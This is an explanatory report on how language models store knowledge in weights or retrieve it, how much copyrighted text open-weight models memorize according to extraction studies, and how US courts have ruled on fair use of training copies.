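# Open-weight and hosted language models: how storing knowledge in weights or retrieving it affects copyright exposure and deployment

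## Where a model's knowledge sits and where the model runs

A language model is a computer program that produces text based on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and the input it is given. The input can be a question alone or a question with documents that other software has just looked up. An organization using a language model must also decide whether to run it on its own machines or a provider's. These decisions matter for copyright because each arrangement creates different copies of other people's writing, held by different parties.

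### Weights and retrieval

Current language models are neural networks. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, describe such a network as interconnected nodes, with numbers representing the strength of the connections. Those numbers are the weights, also called parameters. A training algorithm works through many examples and, at each step, adjusts the weights so that the model describes the examples slightly better.

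Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The usual starting dose is 5 mg." The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the words up to "5". If the token "mg" gets probability p, the standard measure of error is −log p (the natural logarithm), which is about 3.9 when p is 0.02, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

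A model answers a question with the same computation it uses in training, but without adjusting the weights. The weights turn the question into probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) explains that a model usually has access to its training dataset only during training. If the model later states the right dose, the answer comes from the weights alone, not from a lookup. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state in this way, without being given a document.

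A model's parametric knowledge stops at a date. Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, was trained on data up to January 2026, according to the company's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so its weights hold nothing from a book published in March 2026. Weights normally store statistical patterns rather than the books themselves, but near-exact copies of some training texts can be recovered from them. This is called memorization, and deliberately making a model output such text is called extraction.

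A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, adds passages from stored documents to a model's input. Someone first assembles the documents into a corpus and builds an index to make it searchable. When a question arrives, software finds the relevant passages, and the model uses them to compose its answer. The weights do not change, so a new edition of a book can be added to the corpus without further training. The corpus can be as large as the web. With the search function described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model answers questions about established facts directly, searches when a question depends on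 recent or changing information, and cites the pages it finds. The model still uses its weights to interpret the question and the passages, and parametric knowledge can enter the answer.

### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Whether a model's knowledge comes from its weights or from a corpus is a separate choice from whether those weights are public or stay with a provider. People often confuse the two, for instance by assuming that a model on their own computer must be answering from their own documents, or that a model with public weights must also have public sources.

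An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, says that open-source software generally comes under standard licenses with broad rights, while open-weight models often carry custom terms on matters such as commercial use and redistribution. For example, Willison reports that Moonshot's license for an earlier model, Kimi K2, requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

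A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Customers send and receive text through an app or a programming interface, and the weights never leave the provider. Claude Fable 5.2 works this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface, then released the weights for download in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Other companies also run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, which Cooley calls managed inference. Their customers use an open-weight model without holding the weights. It therefore helps to distinguish the developer, who trains the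 model, from the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or an organization.

Since the two choices are independent, there are four combinations, and all of them are in use or on offer today.

| | Answers from its weights | Answers from a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Claude Fable 5.2 with web search switched off | OpenEvidence, a search service for doctors |
| **Open-weight model on the deployer's machines** | Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloaded and used on its own | Amazon Ergo, connected to the deployer's own index |

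*AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a US service that helps doctors find information in medical journals. Amazon (2026) released the weights of a newer system, Ergo, on December 1. It told customers that they could run the model on their own hardware and suggested that legal teams use it to check documents against a policy. The index that selects the documents is separate software, which the deployer adds.

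Hosted models are still months ahead of open-weight models in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the task, and in cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

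### A clinic and a handbook

A clinic might want an agent to answer its doctors' questions from a medical handbook. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching, reading what it finds and searching again. The handbook is under copyright, and its publisher releases a new edition every year or two. The clinic has lawfully bought a digital copy of the current edition but has no agreement with the publisher about AI.

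The clinic is imaginary, but US clinicians already put many medical questions to AI. A JAMA study, summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), counted about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, which are topics a handbook covers. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use, not accuracy. In December 2026 the company offered an enterprise version to every US health system and practice, according to Pennic's *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026).

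The clinic has four options. The first is to subscribe to a hosted model and ask it questions without supplying the handbook. The answers then depend on the developer's training data, which may or may not have included some edition of the handbook.

Or it can download an open-weight model, run it on its own machines and rely on the knowledge in its weights. It could use the model as it comes, or train it further on the text of the handbook (fine-tuning), so that some of the book's content passes into the weights.

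The clinic could instead combine a hosted model with retrieval. It might upload the whole handbook for the provider to store and index, or keep the corpus and index in-house and send the provider only the passages relevant to each question. It might also choose a service that already has licensed medical texts to search. OpenEvidence has such a license from the JAMA Network, according to the French-language site iamedicale in *OpenEvidence* (2026).

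Finally, the clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where it also keeps the handbook and its index. A local reference corpus is a corpus and index that the deployer or user controls and that an agent can consult. The term describes where the documents are, so it also covers a clinic that keeps its own index but sends passages to a hosted model.

### The copyright rules in brief

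Copyright protects expression but not facts or ideas. Anyone may state that the usual starting dose of a drug is 5 mg, even if they learned it from a handbook, but the handbook's paragraph explaining that dose belongs to its authors or publisher. Creative Commons applies this distinction to models, which it says extract facts, general patterns and statistical relationships from existing works. However, a computer cannot extract facts from a text without first copying the protected words around them. Creative Commons notes that courts and policymakers have largely accepted that training involves reproductions, and the argument is now about what kind of copies these are and what they are for.

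Three of a copyright owner's exclusive rights matter most here. The reproduction right covers making copies, including digital ones. The distribution right covers passing copies to the public, for example by sale or lending. European law adds the right of making available to the public, which covers offering a work so that people can access it when and where they choose. The standard example is putting a file on an open website, even if nobody downloads it. If the clinic scans the handbook into an index, the reproduction right is at issue, and posting the index online for other clinics also raises the distribution and making-available rights.

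Not all unlicensed copying is unlawful. In the United States the main defense is fair use, and a judge who considers it weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work;
- the nature of the work, with more room for copying from factual writing than from fiction;
- how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
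- the effect on the market for the work or its value.

No single factor settles the matter, and no fixed number of words is safe to copy. US courts are assessing AI training case by case, and the results differ with the facts.

The European Union has no general defense of this kind, only a list of specific exceptions. The most important one for AI is the text-and-data-mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It allows users to copy lawfully accessed works for automated analysis that aims to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Commercial users may rely on it too, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable so that the software collecting the texts can detect it. Users may keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires. Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions have a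 separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of. Creative Commons counts AI training as a form of text and data mining, but adds that the scope of the exceptions, the opt-outs and the meaning of lawful access are still debated.

Direct liability for copyright infringement falls on whoever makes the copy or does something else reserved to the copyright holder, and in the United States it does not depend on intent. Secondary liability falls on people who were closely enough involved in someone else's infringement, for example by inducing it, or by profiting from it when they had the power to stop it. The two can be hard to separate with language models, because an output depends on how the developer trained the model, how the deployer set it up and what the user typed.

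Lee and colleagues follow US copyright law through eight stages, from the creation of training data to the finished output, and argue that a choice at one stage can alter the legal risk at another. For example, how a developer assembled the training data can affect whether an output is fair use, and users' prompts can affect whether a system's maker is secondarily liable. Some of the clinic's exposure may therefore come from decisions a developer made long before the clinic subscribed to a hosted model or downloaded an open-weight one.

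## How much training text the weights retain

A clinic that acquires a model also acquires any training text retained in its weights. Researchers can test for this text, and their results vary greatly between books. Most of the open-weight models they have tested hold little recoverable text from most books, but one holds almost all of the first Harry Potter novel.

### What counts as memorization

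Courts, litigants and scholars have used the word "memorization" in different senses. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) proposes a stricter definition. A model has memorized a particular training text if someone can get a copy of it back out of the model, and that copy is nearly exact and covers a substantial portion of the text. Stating the usual starting dose of a drug does not show that a model has memorized a drug handbook, because one fact is not a substantial portion of a book. Explaining the dose in different words does not show it either, because the explanation is not a near-exact copy.

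Three related terms describe how a copy comes out of a model:

- Extraction is the deliberate kind. A researcher might type in half a page of the handbook and check whether the model continues with the other half.
- Regurgitation means that the model generates the copy, whatever the user intended. A doctor might ask about a dose and get the handbook's own paragraph back.
- Reconstruction means that someone obtains the copy by any method at all, including direct analysis of the weights.

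On this definition, memorization happens during training, and an output only reveals it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and showed long passages of its articles coming out of ChatGPT, OpenAI instead blamed the prompts, which it said the newspaper had manipulated. But a short prompt does not contain the article that follows it, so the article has to come from the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes copyright too, since anyone who measures it precisely enough and turns the digits into letters can read any article they like. In his example, however, the measuring instructions contain all the information. None of this settles whether the weights are a "copy" in the legal sense. A developer can also filter memorized text out of the answers, but this does not change the weights.

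### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store. A model can predict much of an ordinary text without having seen it, because it has learned the patterns of the language. The researchers therefore trained small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

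Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1/2,048 and saves no bits, while one that predicts every token with certainty saves all 704. The total saving across the dataset is the amount memorized.

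As the training datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at a plateau roughly proportional to the size of the model. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The figure was around 3.6 across models. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models used little of the extra precision for storage.

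The figure from Morris and colleagues depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which was measured using made-up facts instead of random tokens. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels. Morris and colleagues also note that their figure is a lower bound, since training does not necessarily find the most efficient way to store the data.

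Still, 3.6 bits is good enough for a rough calculation. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The models in the random-token experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so this estimate extrapolates to a model 400 times larger. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, the average would be only 0.02 bits per token. Choosing between two equally likely tokens takes a whole bit, so the weights cannot contain a copy of everything the developer trained on.

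The weights can easily contain a copy of some of the training text. Suppose that a model with a general knowledge of English needs 3 more bits to store each token of a novel. A novel of 100,000 tokens then needs 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, and 28.8 billion bits would hold 96,000 such novels. No real model uses its whole capacity this way, because it also has to store grammar, facts and other information, but one complete novel would take up only about a hundred-thousandth of the space. The average of 0.002 bits is therefore no evidence that a particular book is absent.

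### Why some passages stay and others fade

Each time a passage appears in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the passage's tokens slightly more probable. Adjustments for other texts then partly undo the change. A single appearance may therefore have almost no lasting effect, but a passage that appears hundreds of times is reinforced each time.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much training text could be extracted from GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with public training data. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a training text and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. Success was more likely with a larger model, more copies of the text in the training data, or a longer prompt. In a sample that deliberately overrepresented duplicated text, a tenfold increase in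 model size added 19 percentage points to the success rate. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of sequences from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt, so a test with short prompts misses much of the text the model can reproduce.

GPT-2, which was trained on different data, provided a check on whether the larger models were simply better at guessing. It completed about 6% of the same sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

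These were still observations of text that happened to be duplicated, and text that people copy often may also be easier to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Into the training data they inserted passages from books, encyclopedia articles and other texts, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies led to stronger memorization, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger training set, so memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the data.

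Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. A model given the passages only in the last quarter memorized more than one given them throughout.

In one study, when passages from popular and obscure books appeared equally often in the training text, there was no noticeable difference in how well the smaller models memorized them and only a slight difference in the larger ones. This suggests that fame matters mainly because famous books get copied. A bestselling novel is often quoted online, and a training set may include several editions. A medical handbook behind a paywall probably has fewer copies online, which makes extensive memorization less likely, though a developer may have trained on a pirated copy several times.

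### The probability of a passage

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The useful question is how often a given passage appears. For a passage of 50 tokens, the answer is the product of the 50 token probabilities, each computed on the assumption that all the earlier tokens came out right:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

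The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent tries is then 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. The table shows the results if every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Chance of the exact 50-token passage | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | about 3.4 quadrillion |

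Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a passage. A model that assigns 90% probability to each correct next token, far more than is typical for ordinary prose, still reproduces a 50-token passage exactly only about once in 200 tries. Even a 0.1% chance of reproducing such a passage is therefore much higher than normal for text of that length.

Researchers who have the weights can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage without running thousands of tries. They feed the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each token. This method, called probabilistic extraction, finds text that a single try would miss. In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact continuation. Its most likely continuation was slightly different, so a test that checked only that one would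 have recorded a failure.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) argue that near-verbatim copies should count as extracted text, since a passage with one changed dash is still the same passage for copyright purposes. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia. The model's most likely continuation was an exact match for 0.61% of the sequences. Probabilistic extraction raised this to 1.42%, and allowing up to five token edits raised it to 2.57%. The last figure is a lower bound because their search does not find every variant.

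### When a match is evidence

A match can also occur without memorization. Any good model will complete "Thank you for your" with a likely word, and any chatbot will repeat a sentence the user has just typed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memorization from predictability by comparing training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. It tested OLMo 2 32B on the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the older passages, but the estimated rate of false matches was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

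To show that a model has memorized text, researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. The standard matters in lawsuits. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticized *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted any run of five matching words, prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, which can give away some of the wording, and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. For a typical book, this produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many short matches will occur by chance. Cooper had heard from people who wanted to use the 85–90% figure in litigation.

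Cooper accepts that the same paper found some genuine copies hundreds of words long, and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier. Cooper is not neutral, having been lead author of several of the studies that use the stricter standard. But the Wikipedia comparison supports the criticism, because five-word matches are weak evidence if a quarter of 10-token matches may be false.

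Others doubt that even longer matches prove memorization. Morris and colleagues note that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and that people can get models to output almost any string. When they trained models on increasingly large sets of real text with all duplicates removed, the share of training sequences they could extract fell until it was nearly the same as for unseen text. They attributed the remaining matches to generalization. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a related test, which removes every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data and checks whether a model can still complete them. Many of the memorized texts identified in the paper were software licenses.

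Cooper and colleagues reply that removing exact copies leaves near-copies behind, such as the many versions of a software license. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Morris and colleagues worked with small models and carefully deduplicated text, where there was little left to extract. Commercial training sets are less carefully deduplicated, and the books that models have memorized are often ones with many copies in circulation.

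### Books in open-weight models

Copyright claims concern particular works, so an average memorization rate over a whole training set is of little use in assessing them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that people shared by torrent and Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included works by authors who had sued Meta, very popular titles and obscure ones.

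The study divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every 10 characters. It used the first 50 tokens of each window as the prompt and computed the probability that the model would generate the next 50. A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage. The work took more than 3,000 experiments and the equivalent of 394 days of computing time on a single graphics processor.

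For most models and most books, they found little or no memorized text, but the exceptions were large. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for two novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Passages with at least a 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
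| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on Books3, so training on a book does not determine whether a model memorizes it. At the standard 0.1% threshold, about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the same model's extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. A company could therefore accurately report a low average rate even if its model had memorized entire novels.

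Models of similar size can memorize different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with roughly 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Within the Llama family, newer versions generally memorized more than older ones of the same size. The result also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

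The researchers checked their method on text that the models could not have memorized. They ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended, and they ran Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on titles from Books3. Only copyright notices and famous quotations, which circulate widely elsewhere, reached the threshold.

Every prompt in these measurements was real text from the book, so someone would need half the book to recover the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to extract a whole book from its beginning. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for the most probable continuation, using the model's own output as the prompt for each new stretch. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they added the next chapter heading whenever it did. This produced a nearly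 exact copy of the 304-page novel, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case and add that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

In their July 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B again with a more sensitive method. They paired each book from the training data with a newer book by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and took the highest probability in the newer book as the ceiling for ordinary prediction. These ceilings ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*.

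But much of that text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 tries, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was reachable word for word, or 18.7% with small variations. The paper proposes to call text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and can be extracted in a realistic number of tries. For the clinic, the share reachable in a realistic number of tries is the better guide to what a doctor might see on the screen, while the share that passes the comparison is closer to what the weights contain.

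Evidence on newer models is thinner. The most detailed experiments of 2026 still use OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested AMALIA, a Portuguese model, on its own training data. In over 99% of samples, the model's continuation matched the original for no more than six consecutive words. This result is encouraging, but it is an average over web documents and considers only the single most likely continuation, so it could miss a few heavily memorized works. None of these experiments covers Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, the open-weight models a clinic would be more likely to choose today. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that long passages of copyrighted books can also be recovered from some hosted models.

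### Training choices that reduce memorization

Because models are more likely to memorize repeated text, developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated text before training. Most developers already remove duplicate documents, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Some also remove repeated paragraphs, sentences or shorter strings from within documents, which catches passages that many websites quote. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Lee and others in which removing exact repeated strings cut verbatim memorization about tenfold.

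Deduplication takes some computing time but saves training time that would otherwise go to repeated text. Its main weakness is that it is incomplete. Searching trillions of tokens for matches takes so much computation that developers commonly split the data and search each part separately, which misses duplicates that are in different parts. Near-copies, such as a lightly revised second edition of a handbook, also get through. According to *Merlin*, they contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact copies.

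Developers also have a reason to repeat text on purpose. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have run out of high-quality public text and now train on the same data several times. Removing duplicates helps less if the model then trains on every remaining document more than once.

Another approach, called Goldfish loss, changes what the model learns from each text. In ordinary training, every token counts toward the error being reduced. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of that error, and leaves out the same ones whenever the passage comes up again. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, it has to guess them when reproducing the passage, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows diverge from the original. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, used this method and tested it by planting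 passages from public-domain books in the training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that continuations from both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models resembled the originals no more than unrelated books did, however often the passages had appeared.

The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the skipped tokens, so it learns less from each document. The Apertus result also comes from planted passages that were identical each time. If a passage exists in several slightly different versions, different tokens may be skipped in each, and the model could then learn from one version what it missed in another.

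*Hubble* suggests two cheaper measures: using more training data overall and placing sensitive texts early in training. Adding data only helps a developer who has more good data. To place sensitive texts early, the developer must know in advance which texts are sensitive, and a model that no longer retains a text's wording may lose its content as well. Carlini and colleagues discuss a stricter option, differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights. They say it makes training slow and expensive and produces worse models, and it does not protect text that occurs many times.

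A model can retain facts without retaining their wording. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies, the models could still answer questions about the person. Given only a name, the larger model did better than one trained on repeated exact copies, at least when the biography appeared often. However, models trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the originals. The biography results suggest that a model could learn a dose from a handbook without being able to recite the paragraph that contains it.

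A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its handbook chooses how to train it, and the usual method favors memorization. The handbook is a small dataset, the model may go through it several times, and it comes at the end of training. One precaution is to predict which passages the model is most likely to memorize and leave them out. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and a collection of computer code. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk cut the memorization rate from 3.71% to 1.86%, while removing a random 10% left it at 3.65%. In a handbook, however, the riskiest 10% might include the standard warnings and dosing instructions that recur from chapter to chapter, which a doctor most needs the model to get right.

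## Copyright in the copies made for training

The clinic has to copy its handbook before it can fine-tune a model on it. Developers likewise copy millions of works to train a new model. The finished model may retain almost none of a book's wording, as Cooper and colleagues found for most books, but the developer has copied the whole book several times. The main US rulings on AI and copyright so far concern these copies, not the weights.

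### The copies that come before the model

Verfassungsblog (2025) lists the operations in training that usually involve copying: putting works into a dataset, formatting them, and processing them during training and testing. For a single book, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The developer acquires the book by downloading a file, saving a web page or scanning a printed copy.
2. It stores the file, usually with backups, and may keep it for later models.
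3. Software extracts the text, strips out page numbers and duplicates, and saves a cleaned version.
4. Software splits the text into tokens, replaces each token with a number and saves the numbers. They look nothing like prose, but the same software can turn them back into the text.
5. During training, processors load the numbers into memory in batches, once for each pass through the data.

The batches may stay in memory for less than a second, while the stored files can last for years. Under US law, something counts as a copy only if it lasts for more than a transitory period, so the stored files matter most there. The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", so even the batches need an exception.

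All five steps happen before anyone downloads the weights or sends the model a question, so the developer's exposure for these copies is the same whether it later publishes the weights or keeps them on its own servers. A clinic that uses a finished model did not make these copies, but if it fine-tunes a model on its handbook, it repeats the steps on a small scale and needs its own defense.

### Three US rulings and a pending case

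| Case | Court and date | What the defendant trained | Were the training copies fair use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal district court, Northern California, June 2025 | Claude, a hosted model | Yes | Settled; final approval pending in January 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Same court, June 2025 | Llama, an open-weight model | Yes, on the evidence presented | A separate claim about distribution remained open in early 2026 |
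| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, September 29, 2026 | A legal search tool | No | Upheld a ruling on part of the case |
| *In re OpenAI* | Federal district court, Southern New York | The models behind ChatGPT | Undecided | Motions pending in November 2026 |

In *Bartz*, Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It kept both sets in a central library and chose texts from it for training. Judge William Alsup assessed the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately.

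In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) quotes his description of the technology as "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. Scanning the printed books was fair use for a narrower reason, which was that Anthropic had bought each book, destroyed the paper copy and kept one digital replacement for internal use.

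According to Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026), Alsup found that all four fair-use factors weighed against excusing Anthropic's pirated library, and the company had kept some of the files even after deciding not to train on them. He also wrote that pirating a book that is available for purchase is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer uses the file immediately and then discards it. But he did not rest his decision on that point, so it carries less weight with other judges.

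Alsup sent the claim over the pirated library to trial, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for willful infringement, so an award for 500,000 works could range from $375 million to $75 billion. The settlement sets no precedent, but other developers can use it to get an idea of what a pirated library can cost.

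*Kadrey* was decided two days after *Bartz*. Meta publishes Llama's weights and Anthropic does not publish Claude's, but Judge Vincent Chhabria also found the training "highly transformative". Unlike Alsup, he treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries, which are online collections that share books without permission, as a step toward training and not as a separate use. One claim about the downloads survived, on which neither side had asked for a ruling. The authors argued that Meta had distributed their books by torrenting them, because torrent software usually uploads pieces of a file to other people while it downloads the rest. Baker Botts notes that music publishers made a similar claim against Anthropic in January 2026.

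Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that Llama reproduced their writing or reduced their sales. Later measurements suggest that whether Llama reproduces a plaintiff's writing could vary from one author to another. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of Richard Kadrey's novel but a substantial part of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. However, much of that text would almost never appear in normal use.

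*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first US appeals court ruling on AI training, and the AI company lost. Ross sold a search tool for lawyers that answered typed questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy. To train the tool, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The trial judge found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

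Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes the appeals court's reasoning. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, but the court looked at the product's purpose. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross cited software cases in which courts had allowed copying needed to make programs work together. The court replied that Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions and had used the headnotes because that was faster. Ross had copied only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court regarded each one as a complete work. Ross also intended to replace Westlaw, which settled the question of market harm.

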